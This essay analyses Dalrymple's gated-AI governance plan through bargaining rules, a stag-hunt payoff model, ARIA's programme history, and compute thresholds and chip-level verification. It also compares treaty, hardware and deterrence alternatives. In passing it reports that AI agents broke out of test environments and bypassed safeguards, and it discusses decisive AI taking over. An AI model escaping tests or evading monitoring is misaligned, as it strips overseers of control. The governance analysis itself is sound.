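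Proportional vetoes are a promising answer to Gregg and Jeff. When every improvement needs unanimous consent, two people can block everything. With proportional vetoes, two people among eight billion couldn't block any option that most others approved, unless the list contained billions of options. A persecuted minority of 10 per cent could still block the policies it feared most. The vetoes could be applied before the bargaining solver runs, so that it chooses only among the remaining policies.

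The voting rule gives considerable power to whoever draws up the list of options. Suppose there are ten options and 11 per cent of the voters all rank the same one last. They can block it even if everybody else approves, because a group of that size can veto one option in ten. If somebody adds a slightly milder version of the same policy, the group can still veto only one of the eleven options, so if it blocks the original it can't also block the milder version. In Dalrymple's procedure, the agenda-setting system would have this power.

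Dong and colleagues also assume that voters are truthful, and leave open how well their rules work when voters lie. Another open problem is how to calculate the full set of acceptable options when there are infinitely many, as there would be if a policy could vary continuously.

Paul Goldberg, a member of the same team, worked on a stricter standard, under which every stakeholder must accept the chosen mixture of options. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) presents an algorithm that proposes mixtures to stakeholders, who only have to answer yes or no. It either finds a mixture that everyone accepts or proves that there isn't one.

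In one example from Choo and colleagues, no single option is acceptable to all three stakeholders, but they all accept a mixture with shares of 25, 60 and 15 per cent. In another, two stakeholders each insist on at least a 60 per cent share for a different option, so no mixture can work. Choo and colleagues argue that people should then change the options instead of searching for a compromise among them.

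Mixtures suit systems that make many small decisions. A company could send 90 per cent of its traffic to a powerful model and 10 per cent to a more reliable one, and everybody would get roughly the promised average. But a coalition would draw a planetary policy from the mixture only once. A government that accepted the lottery beforehand might be much less willing to accept the result if it lost.

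Choo and colleagues also prove that the number of questions must grow at least in proportion to the number of stakeholders, because any stakeholder the algorithm doesn't ask might be the one who would refuse. Asking two hundred governments would be easy, but if every citizen were a stakeholder, the algorithm would need at least one worldwide referendum.

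## Would rival powers agree to take part?

A bargaining procedure is no use if the most powerful players don't take part. In 2024, Dalrymple used a small piece of game theory to argue that they might join voluntarily.

Dalrymple called it his "most aspirational theory of change". It required a scientific consensus that gated AI could end the acute risk period in under 15 years and yield more than 5 per cent of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime. Using only gated AI would then become a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player would keep to the agreement out of self-interest as long as it expected the others to do the same.

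ARIA hoped to change the rivals' beliefs, since it could not change their interests. Dalrymple guessed that in 2024 people expected the gated path to take 30 years and yield 3 per cent of unconstrained AI's value along the way. He thought a successful programme would shift these expectations to 13 years and 6 per cent. He hoped the path would actually take 10 years and yield about 17 per cent. So the plan could work even if the rest of the world remained too pessimistic about it.

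### Three games

Two rivals who must choose between restraint and racing could be in any of three situations, which game theorists know by name.

- **Deadlock.** Both players would rather race each other than both hold back. There is nothing to agree on.
- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Both would be better off if both held back, but each does better by racing, whatever the other does. They may sign an agreement, but each then has a reason to break it.
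- **Stag hunt.** Holding back is best if the other player holds back, and racing is best if the other races. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and a hunter who waits for the stag while the other chases a hare goes hungry.

A stag hunt has two Nash equilibria, one in which both players hold back and one in which both race. Dalrymple wanted to move the world from deadlock to a stag hunt.

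### The model

Dalrymple's model has two identical players, which might be countries or companies. Each chooses once between gated AI and the mainstream path, which means racing with unrestricted AI. One player wins the race, and the winner's type of AI determines what happens to both.

He measures outcomes on a scale where an accident is worth 0 to everybody and winning with unrestricted AI, without an accident, is worth 1. His main assumptions are these:

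- Unrestricted AI causes an accident with a probability of 50 per cent, and gated AI with a probability of 0.6 per cent.
- If both players make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A player who uses gated AI against a racing rival wins only 5 per cent of the time.
- Someone who loses to unrestricted AI, and survives, gets 0.10.
- Winning with gated AI is worth 0.66, in the case where the job takes 10 years. The loser gets at least 99 per cent as much, or about 0.65.

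These assumptions give one player's average payoff for each pair of choices:

- Both use gated AI: 0.994 × (0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.65) ≈ 0.66, allowing for rounding.
- Both race: 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10) ≈ 0.28.
- You race and your rival doesn't: 0.95 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.65 ≈ 0.51.
- Your rival races and you don't: 0.05 × 0.66 + 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.10 ≈ 0.08.

| | Your rival uses gated AI | Your rival races |
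|---|---|---|
| **You use gated AI** | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| **You race** | 0.51 | 0.28 |

The choice between using gated AI and racing is a stag hunt, in which each power does best by matching its rival. If the rival uses gated AI, a power gets a payoff of 0.66 by doing the same and 0.51 by racing, so it has no reason to cheat. But if the rival races, the power gets 0.28 by racing too and only 0.08 by holding back.

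Holding back alone is unattractive because it hardly makes anyone safer. When both players race, the chance of an accident is 50 per cent. If one stops, the other still wins 95 per cent of the time, and the chance of an accident falls only to about 47.5 per cent.

### The price of waiting

The figure of 0.66 comes from a formula for the share of unrestricted AI's value that players keep if they take the gated path. Dalrymple calls this share α:

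α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ.

Here *T* is the number of years until the acute risk period ends, and α₀ is the fraction of unrestricted AI's value that gated AI yields during those years. The discount factor γ makes later benefits count for less. Dalrymple set it at 1/1.0533, using the American central bank's interest rate of 5.33 per cent at the time. The second term, γᵀ, is the value of everything after year *T*, when people can safely use AI without the restrictions.

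For 10 years and 16.9 per cent, γ¹⁰ is about 0.595, so

α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 ≈ 0.66.

With his other assumptions unchanged, the game is a deadlock if α is below about 28 per cent, a prisoner's dilemma between 28 and 51 per cent, and a stag hunt above that. His scenarios, and the limits in his theory of change, come out as follows:

| | Years | Value along the way | α | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
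| Perception in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 23% | Deadlock |
| Perception after success | 13 | 6% | 54% | Stag hunt |
| Reality after success | 10 | 16.9% | 66% | Stag hunt |
| Limits in the theory of change | 15 | 5% | 49% | Prisoner's dilemma |

So the stated limits are slightly too generous. At 5 per cent, the job could take at most about 14 years, and a 15-year job would need to yield about 9 per cent. Dalrymple presumably chose 15 and 5 as round numbers, and the gap is small compared with the other uncertainties.

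The value gated AI yields along the way matters surprisingly little. If it yielded nothing for 13 years, α would still be about 51 per cent, just enough for a stag hunt. Time matters much more. Starting from 13 years and 6 per cent, a two-year delay would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

How long a party would wait depends heavily on the interest rate it applies. If a project yields 5 per cent along the way, a patient government that discounts the future at 1 per cent a year would accept a wait of about 74 years, while an investor who wants a 15 per cent return would accept about five. Dalrymple's model treats countries and companies alike, but they may well disagree about whether the same deal is worth taking.

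### A 95 per cent safety tax?

When Dalrymple published the thesis, a reader in an online discussion objected that giving up all but 5 per cent of AI's value amounted to a "95% safety tax". The reader doubted that anyone would adopt the plan for economic reasons, and thought it would need worldwide enforcement to stop bad actors from relaxing the constraints. Another reader replied that the 5 per cent probably applied only until the acute risk period ended.

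The formula supports the reply. Over the whole future, players who wait 13 years at 6 per cent lose 46 per cent of the value rather than 94 per cent, because the years after the restrictions count too. That is still a very large loss, but in the model it is worth accepting to avoid a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

The objection is stronger for the people who would have to pay the tax. A company with investors and loans can't pay its staff for 13 years with profits it expects in year 14. An elected government might lose office long before the benefits arrive. The model leaves out these problems. They are the best reason to care about value in the intervening years, even though the formula gives it so little weight.

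Players would also face the choice again every year, whereas in the model they choose only once. This could help, because the temptation to leave is greatest at the beginning, unless the project falls behind. For example, after five years of a 13-year project that is on schedule, only eight years remain, and α has risen from 54 to about 68 per cent.

Kolly and Segerie had raised a similar objection to the 2023 version, saying it had a "high alignment tax". They thought the major AI companies would have to stop developing ever larger models for at least a year, and perhaps longer if the simulations needed a lot of computing power. A later reviewer of their explanation doubted that this would be politically feasible even if all the technical parts worked.

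### How frightened would the players have to be?

Dalrymple chose the 50 per cent chance of an accident as the least confident answer to a question with two possible outcomes, using a mathematical measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The figure isn't based on evidence. It may be a fair way to express total ignorance, but governments that think they know more will use their own figures.

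If α is 66 per cent, gated AI remains an equilibrium only while both players estimate the risk of an accident at more than about 34 per cent. If α is 54 per cent, the perception Dalrymple hoped to create, their estimates must exceed about 47 per cent. A government that estimated the risk at 10 per cent would agree to wait only about two years, even with gated AI yielding 16.9 per cent of the value in the meantime.

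In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's explanation, Dalrymple wrote that decision-makers would join a coalition only if they believed that the winner of a race would still face a "nontrivial" chance of existential catastrophe. He was optimistic that this belief was already widespread. But in his later model, even a 10 per cent risk, which is nontrivial, is far too low to persuade them to join.

However, more patient players can settle on gated AI even if they are less afraid. Dalrymple also tested the model with a 1 per cent interest rate, which he associated with the distant future. At that rate, with a 10-year project yielding 16.6 per cent, gated AI becomes an equilibrium once the players put the risk above about 9 per cent. Above about 90 per cent, the conflict disappears, because racing is a mistake even against a rival who races.

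Recent events may have made some governments more worried. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) reports that AI agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. In the model, greater fear of accidents makes agreement easier. But a minister could take these incidents seriously and still think that 34 per cent was an absurdly high estimate of the chance of losing everything.

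### Would the winner share?

Whether rival powers would take part depends heavily on Dalrymple's assumption that the loser of a gated race gets 99 per cent of the winner's payoff. If α is 66 per cent, racing becomes the better choice when the loser's share falls below 49 per cent. If α is 54 per cent, that threshold rises to 86 per cent.

Nearly equal shares made some sense in the 2022-23 version, where a bargaining solver would weigh every stakeholder's gains. They are harder to justify for gatekeepers. A certificate might prove that an AI will keep a power grid stable, but it wouldn't oblige the company that owns the AI to share its profits with a foreign competitor. That would take a separate treaty, which would have to hold even if one player got far ahead. Even with such a treaty, a government might refuse 99 per cent of the wealth if receiving it depended on a rival's permission.

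### Unequal players

Real rivals differ in strength, and the leader has less to fear from a race. Suppose one player would win 80 per cent of the time if both raced, with everything else as in the 10-year case. Its payoff from such a race rises from 0.28 to 0.41, while the weaker player's falls to 0.14.

The leader and the laggard would both still prefer an agreement, but the leader needs to be more confident that its rival will take part. In the original model, a player should choose gated AI if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above 57 per cent. With unequal players, this threshold rises to about 69 per cent for the leader and falls to about 29 per cent for the laggard. Any campaign for an agreement should therefore concentrate on the leader, who will probably be harder to convince.

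Adding players makes agreement harder. Suppose there are ten, and any one of them racing would ruin the agreement for the rest. Each must then be at least 57 per cent sure that the other nine will all hold back. If their choices are independent, that means being about 94 per cent sure of each one. A moderate level of trust that is enough for two players to reach an agreement would therefore be too little for ten.

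### Why a stag hunt can still fail

Two identical players who believe every number in Dalrymple's model could still end up racing, because if each expects its rival to race, each does better by racing too. A scientific consensus that gated AI works wouldn't be enough to prevent this, since each player also needs to know that its rival accepts the consensus and will act on it.

The players need more trust when the deal offers them less. The 57 per cent threshold applies to the reality Dalrymple hoped for. With the perceptions he expected after a successful programme, 13 years and 6 per cent, each player would have to be about 87 per cent sure that the other would not race. A player would gain only about 0.03 by joining an agreement that holds but lose about 0.20 if the other raced, so a government could decline out of reasonable caution.

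Letting each side check what the other is doing would help. Secret cheating doesn't pay in a stag hunt, so inspectors would mainly reassure each side. An agreement would also need penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, where secret cheating does pay.

Proof certificates could provide some of this reassurance, because each side could run the checking program itself. But a valid certificate might belong to a different system from the one the rival is using, which Ammann lists as an open problem in the 2026 thesis. The certificate may also need to avoid revealing secrets. Even if researchers solved both problems, a certificate for one system wouldn't show that the rival has no uncertified system elsewhere.

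Current arrangements don't come close to this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the UK's AI Security Institute can't legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of statutory access to models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims among the gaps in regulation. If Britain can't demand access for its own institute, it would be optimistic to expect rival powers to grant it to each other soon.

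### The consortium that was due by 2029

Before the game theory, there was a timetable. The 2023 roadmap in Kolly and Segerie's annex had four stages:

1. Researchers would run early experiments in the third quarter of 2023.
2. AI companies would start their first projects in the last quarter of that year.
3. The companies would formally agree to invest more in the open agency architecture in late 2024 or 2025, and no later than 2028.
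4. An international consortium would build it, with talks starting in 2024.

The roadmap calls the third stage "the critical thing". To reach it, Dalrymple's supporters would need credibility inside the companies, introductions to their chief executives, a clear request, and a public manifesto signed by famous researchers. The consortium had to be credibly under way by 2029 so that people who wanted fast progress wouldn't see it as a slowdown.

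The timetable was very fast, but its order was sensible. Companies would see working examples before anyone asked them for commitments, and governments would come in after that. According to the later review by one of the two authors, however, Dalrymple jumped to the third stage when he joined ARIA. He had funding and a manifesto with well-known co-authors, and the reviewer considered the stage almost complete.

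That seems too generous. Public research funding doesn't commit AI companies to changing what they build, and the early experiments were still mostly missing. The same reviewer wrote that mainstream politicians would not seriously consider a "CERN for AI", an international laboratory like the particle physics one near Geneva.

ARIA planned some international work. Dalrymple proposed joint workshops, research visits, working groups and information-sharing, partly to reduce the incentive to race ahead at the expense of safety. However, he gave priority to countries exempt from ATAS, Britain's security vetting scheme for foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. The United States is exempt and China isn't. This was understandable for a British government agency, but it meant starting with friendly countries, although the problem was how to get rivals to cooperate.

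### ARIA's change of course

The theory of change needed a convincing demonstration, and ARIA's machine-learning strand was supposed to supply much of it. The strand was meant to disprove the claim that an AI with proven safety limits could never compete economically. Dalrymple wanted a certified controller for a complex system that would outperform uncertified ones, at least in simulation.

ARIA first paid teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. It issued the main call in June 2025, offering £18 million to a single non-profit organisation. It cancelled the competition later that year, close to the application deadline.

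Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's November 2025 interview. Every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought many of the abilities he wanted to fund would soon arrive anyway. He told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed.

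At that point ARIA said its conviction in the programme's vision was unchanged. Dalrymple's stated reason concerned technology, and he didn't say rival powers had become less likely to cooperate. In April, ARIA (2026) reported that he had since handed the programme over to Ammann after running it for almost three years.

In May, Ammann's new thesis moved the £18 million to mathematical tools. She also gave a diplomatic reason for the change, judging that timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The resilience work she favoured instead doesn't depend on rival powers trusting one another to cooperate, as in a stag hunt.

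Nobody really tested the game theory, so the lack of an agreement does not show that it failed. Dalrymple predicted what players would do if they believed that gated AI could finish the job quickly enough and bring enough benefit along the way. ARIA never produced the demonstration that might have given them this belief, and no government had to choose between the two paths in his table. Players with the perceptions of 2024 are in deadlock in the model, so it predicts no agreement. Ammann's remark about consensus is also one funder's informed judgement about timing.

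The change of course counts against the wider theory of change, which required rivals to see a demonstration and reach an agreement before unrestricted AI became too dangerous or too profitable to give up. Dalrymple's model includes the length of the gated path but no deadline for the players' decision. If dangerous AI might arrive in three years and a convincing demonstration takes four, the players have to choose before the demonstration can change their beliefs.

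Faster AI progress could make agreement easier or harder in the model. AI that is better at writing proofs might shorten the gated path from 13 years to 8, which would make agreement much easier. But if unrestricted AI improves faster than gated AI, the value players get along the way shrinks relative to what they give up, and more of them may think they can win outright. Experience with capable AI might also make people more or less afraid of accidents.

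## How much central authority does it need?

Dalrymple wrote that reasonable governance "does not mean creating one world government," but he still wanted limits on computing power that nobody could escape. He argued in *A list of core AI safety problems* that dangerous AI seemed to need large amounts of computing hardware, and that governments can control hardware as they do other highly dangerous substances.

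### The powers in the plan

The two versions call for different powers:

| Power | 2022-23 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting large training runs | "Effectively-global" thresholds, with monitoring | None stated; the leading players agree to use only gated AI |
| Guarding the strongest models | Strict control over who can enter the data centres | One secure British institution for the programme's own models |
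| Approving AI systems | A process that human experts set up | Stakeholders decide on each deployment or release |
| Stopping unapproved AI | The protective AI does it | Nobody in particular |
| Checking that others comply | Monitoring of computing power | A shared platform for checking one another's certificates |

When Dalrymple confirmed in 2023 that the protective AI would block unapproved systems, he also pointed to the Open Agency Keyholder Prize, whose name suggests that particular people would hold the keys.

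The 2024 column may be missing the global thresholds, because Dalrymple's 2023 list still includes them and now presents its solutions as those of Safeguarded AI, the later programme.

The British institution would have had much less power than its place in the table might suggest. Dalrymple wanted a diverse board to control what it published or sold, with the sole mission of ensuring that the expected benefits of AI substantially exceeded the risks. The board would have governed only the institution's own models. ARIA cancelled the competition to host the institution.

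Dalrymple proposed detailed rules for the thresholds in July 2023. Above a lower limit, the Frontier threshold, government or international inspectors would watch a training run and test the model for dangerous capabilities during it. They could pause the run at any time, and the company could appeal. Above a higher limit, the Horizon threshold, a run could go ahead only if a supermajority of an international board of experts found the safety case convincing and representatives of the parties to the rules agreed unanimously.

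A training run's total would include the computing power used for any model it built on or took training data from. If a company used 10²² operations to train a small model on text from a model that took 10²⁵, the small model's total would be just over 10²⁵, so the company couldn't get under the limit by copying the larger model.

The limits would rise slightly every day, so that the end of a pause would not bring a sudden jump in capabilities. If someone found a way to train models with less computing power, the board could quickly vote to lower the limits.

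Under these rules, no government could authorise its own giant model while forbidding everyone else's, and no central authority could order anyone to build anything. But Dalrymple left licensing developers, tracking chips and verifying the size of training runs for later work. Inspectors would need those powers to deal with anyone who lied about a run or hid it.

### The case for calling it a singleton

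A critic could argue that any arrangement of this kind amounts to a singleton, at least where AI is concerned:

1. People are safe in the long run only if no unapproved actor gets decisive AI, meaning an AI strong enough to overwhelm everyone else.
2. To make sure of that, someone has to find dangerous projects anywhere in the world and stop them.
3. Whoever can reliably do both has the final say over the most important source of power.

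Governments could go on running schools and collecting taxes, but only because the enforcer let them. In *The Three Filters*, Amadori argues that a large lead in AI would let its owner take over every other country with very little effort or risk, then keep control permanently. He works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for international limits on AI. If he is right, deciding who may have such an AI is close to deciding who may rule the world.

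Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) makes the best-known argument that the world may need an authority like this. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white or grey, but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to make a nuclear bomb from a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could close the physics departments, but the secret would get out. They might then confiscate glass, raid people's homes and execute anyone with the wrong materials. Even in this scenario, which Bostrom calls optimistic, nuclear explosions would destroy many cities.

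Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

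Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he argues that a general ability to survive black balls would require far more preventive policing and global governance, including real-time worldwide surveillance.

But protecting against a particular danger can take much less central authority. To reduce the risk from engineered diseases, for example, Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Dalrymple's thresholds are similar. They would work as long as dangerous AI needed a huge data centre, just as a real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. An AI that anyone could train at home would be more like the nuclear bomb in Bostrom's thought experiment, which anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.

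### Could the world tolerate some unapproved AI?

In the 2022-23 version, the protective AI's job includes preventing unapproved actors from getting decisive AI, so Dalrymple evidently accepted that this was necessary. He later hoped that the world could learn to withstand rogue AI, which makes the need for such prevention less clear. A rogue AI that can empty bank accounts is dangerous but not decisive. Each improvement in security raises the capability an AI needs to be decisive, and so reduces the number of projects that somebody has to stop.

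Bostrom also allows for this. In his terms, a vulnerability closes once people can reasonably afford to stop the technology from causing unacceptable damage.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubt that defence will be enough. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, they expect AI to make possible at least one weapon that is catastrophic and too difficult to defend against. They give biological weapons as an example of a technology that might favour the attacker. Even where the defenders would eventually win, attackers may get capable AI before the defenders have secured everything.

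In both versions, somebody has to keep decisive AI away from people who would misuse it, or persuade them not to build it, until the defences are ready. After that, the need for central authority depends on how well the defences work, and an engineered pandemic would be among the hardest threats to defend against.

### How far would the monitoring have to reach?

An agreement between the leading countries would gain time but probably not permanent safety. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing it elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years. Dalrymple hoped for a process of ten to fifteen years, so he needed nearly worldwide participation or enforcement.

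Nuclear safeguards show that worldwide monitoring doesn't require a world government. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check nuclear material and report what they find, but the agency isn't a singleton, because it has no army and states decide what to do about violations. More than seventy years after Hiroshima, only nine states had nuclear weapons and no non-state group was believed ever to have had one, which Bostrom credits partly to treaties and other efforts against proliferation.

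Five of the nine nuclear powers had tested a bomb before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, so the treaty's record is better than the total suggests, but it did not stop the other four. The world has survived nine nuclear powers partly because a country with a few bombs can't conquer the rest. If a single superintelligence could, monitoring would have to work every time. The nuclear record is therefore good evidence that monitoring can work without a central ruler, but much weaker evidence that it would be reliable enough.

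Dalrymple also had the idea of building some of the monitoring into the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) develops this into a design with a tamper-proof enclosure around the AI chip and a separate guarantee processor that checks what the chip does. The owner could then prove that a training run stayed below an agreed limit without handing over the model.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report that ARIA commissioned, concludes that even with the chips, countries would eventually need some international body or forum. It would set a standard for the design and keep a register of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. Inspectors from the body, the main member states or both would oversee production. The factories might have security cameras and one representative from each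 major bloc on site at all times.

Inspectors would also take apart a random sample of the finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone slipped 1,000 compromised devices into a shipment, the chance of catching at least one of them this way would be

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

Checking a sample of devices is useful against a secret project to train a huge model, because the project would need many compromised devices. But Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need only one to get a powerful model out of the system, and the chance of finding it in the sample would be 0.1 per cent. They therefore propose several other layers of checks, and national intelligence agencies would also look for cheats. Even so, the system would be better at catching secret training than theft.

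### Can several powers share the authority?

One reply to the singleton argument is that an authority able to find and stop every dangerous project doesn't necessarily rule the world, because its powers would be narrow. An inspector who can only forbid large training runs can't set taxes or move borders.

A narrow mandate isn't enough on its own, because a singleton in Bostrom's sense can have a narrow job. We can also infer little from the mandate about what the enforcer could do if it ignored it. Whether the enforcer has the kind of AI it denies to others is therefore more important.

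In the 2022-23 version, the founding coalition would have an AI that no objecting country could match. The specification would limit what the AI did, but the coalition's members could later negotiate a broader one. Under the July 2023 rules for training runs, by contrast, inspectors could only inspect the runs and pause them. Anyone trying to use those powers to rule the world would need the cooperation of several governments.

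Another reply is that rival states could share the authority. Aarne and Petrie describe a chip with two guarantee processors, one from each of two blocs that don't trust each other. If the processors give different answers, the device locks. Nested enclosures, one from each bloc, would protect the mechanism that compares the answers. Neither bloc could secretly approve a forbidden use, and countries outside both could trust the chip as long as they believed the blocs wouldn't collude. This duplication might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent, which seems bearable.

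One side effect of the design is that a bloc that can make its own processor disagree can presumably lock the other bloc's chips, which would be a powerful weapon in a trade dispute. And if the two superpowers agreed on everything important, a country outside both blocs would be in much the same position as if there were only one superpower.

The rivals might also check one another without a central authority. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) starts from the problem that there may be no one all parties would trust with deep access to their AI programmes. Dalrymple's shared platform for proof certificates would help with this problem.

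A small version of this already works for AI tests. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes what the evaluators called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary language model. Google DeepMind didn't want to reveal the weights of its Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite model, and the outside evaluators, from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, didn't want to reveal their questions. The two parties approved the code that would run in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, and then the weights and questions went into it in encrypted form. Only the evaluators could decrypt the answers.

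This improves on asking a rival to open its files. However, the enclave belonged to Google, the company took part voluntarily, and everybody knew that the model existed. To prove that a government has no other model hidden elsewhere, you need to know about its chips, and that still requires the register and the inspectors.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) takes shared control further by proposing a federation of local operators, each accountable to the communities it serves, with open protocols between them and no company in charge of the whole. Operators would prove what their machines were running without reading what users did on them. Only people who wanted the most dangerous capabilities would have to prove who and where they were. But someone would still have to decide which capabilities were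 dangerous and deal with any operator that left the federation.

A final reply is that the authority would be temporary. The 2022-23 policy has a shutdown timer, and Dalrymple's thresholds rise daily, so the restrictions would gradually loosen unless people acted to keep them. This makes sense if hardening closes the vulnerability in the meantime. But the authority would still be a singleton until it ended, and its members might not want to give up their power.

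The singleton argument largely succeeds for the 2022-23 version. A large, democratic group might be in charge, but once it had deployed the top-level policy, that policy could block anyone else's AI and no outsider could stop it. However, the policy might never cover taxes or borders, so "a singleton for AI" is a fairer description than "a world government".

The 2024 version has no such enforcer, and each player could withdraw from the agreement. That makes it much more compatible with a multipolar world, but it leaves open what happens when someone withdraws. An unapproved actor may get decisive AI if the others do nothing, but to intervene they need some of the powers that the thesis leaves out.

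### Three rival ways to hold AI back

Other proposals distribute the authority differently, and they help to show what Dalrymple's plan saves and what it costs.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty to halt progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades. An Executive Council would run it, with the United States and China as its first members. The rules are strict:

- The treaty bans any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. That is about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took to train.
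- Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring.
- Nobody may keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. In 2025, that many cost about $500,000.
- Members prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the treaty harder to verify.

The research ban is the most intrusive part. Officials would interview AI researchers, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence on what people were working on. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research, so tracking them would be feasible. If a country or group openly broke the rules, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could escalate from there.

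They concede that a government could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is more dangerous, because if a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it. This is a strong argument against doing nothing as a way to avoid concentrated power.

The treaty involves more surveillance than the 2022-23 plan but gives its enforcers less power, because the ban applies to them too. A corrupt Executive Council would have inspectors, sanctions and ordinary armies, but not the superintelligence that a corrupt founding coalition would have under the earlier plan.

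The hardware approach puts some of the enforcement into the chips. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have proposed provably compliant hardware, which would check that an action met a formal specification before carrying it out. The guarantee processors that grew out of Dalrymple's concept could similarly block any use that broke an agreed set of rules. Alternatively, they could only produce evidence and leave the response to governments.

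Each government can act on evidence or ignore it, but whoever can change the rules controls a chip that enforces them. Aarne and Petrie consider letting each of several approvers veto new rules, making updates expire, and falling back on a baseline set of rules that would serve as a bill of rights. A veto makes the system hard to abuse, but it could also make it hard to fix quickly, for example when a new training method makes the old limit too high.

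Deterrence needs the least central authority. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Superintelligence Strategy* summarises a 2025 plan for states to protect themselves through deterrence and nonproliferation while using AI to grow stronger. The plan's main idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states don't try to gain dominance through AI because they know their rivals would sabotage any project that seemed about to succeed. To keep the peace, states would agree on steps of escalation, put data centres far from cities and let other states see some of what happens inside them. They would also track advanced chips to keep them away from terrorists.

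Under this arrangement, the great powers don't have to obey a common superior. Smaller countries might notice less of a difference from having one, because the great powers would decide where the chips could go.

The plan depends on states knowing when to strike and going no further. The blogger Zvi, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, found it interesting and "highly not crazy", provided its assumptions held. Amadori is far more pessimistic. He expects a superpower about to lose the race would go well beyond sabotaging data centres, and might attack its rival's electricity grid, back a coup or invade. He sees no strong mechanism to stop the fighting before it became nuclear war.

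| | Treaty | Rules in chips | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who decides?** | A council, led at first by the United States and China | Whoever can change the rules | Each great power for itself |
| **What do they watch?** | Chips, training runs and researchers | Chip factories, chips and data centres | Rival projects and the trade in advanced chips |
| **How do they stop a project?** | Sanctions, then harsher measures | The chip refuses to run it | Sabotage |
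| **What if they fail?** | Someone secretly builds superintelligence | The same, or someone misuses the controls | War |

Amadori also rejects the hope that many superintelligences could simply coexist. He argues that advantages in AI compound, so one competitor would probably pull far enough ahead to win before military AI reached the limits of physics and the others caught up. AIs might instead enforce a deal among themselves, but humans would first need to know how to build AIs they could trust with that. He does think weaker AIs could help monitor an agreement between humans, which is close to Dalrymple's 2024 vision of countries checking one another's certificates. But he adds that humans would have to make the agreement before AI became too strong.

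### Limits on computing power wear out

All of these arrangements, except perhaps pure deterrence, rely on powerful AI needing a lot of hardware, which is becoming less true. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement by a factor of about seven on its own.

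The treaty's limits would quickly lose their effect if the compute needed to train a given model fell by a factor of three a year, because that is a hundredfold drop in a little over four years. A model that now takes 10²⁴ operations, which puts it at the edge of the ban, would then take 10²² and need no approval. If an H100 does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about four years to train that model today, but about two weeks after the hundredfold drop.

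Dalrymple hoped the gated path would take ten years. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, but if it does, a single H100 could by then train the same model overnight. An authority that started by inspecting a few large data centres would eventually have to inspect small businesses, and perhaps homes. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and that doing so would certainly be morally undesirable. They therefore want to slow the trend by restricting the research that drives it.

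Dalrymple's rules address the problem by letting experts vote to lower the thresholds. Without such votes, the daily increases in the thresholds would make the problem worse. If the limit doubled each year while algorithms became three times as efficient, the rules would allow six times as much effective computing power as the year before.

A limit on training doesn't affect models that people have already downloaded. DeepSeek, for example, has released the weights of its R1 model, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained an AI that could cause a catastrophe, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new ones. If its weights were public, that could mean controlling every computer able to run it.

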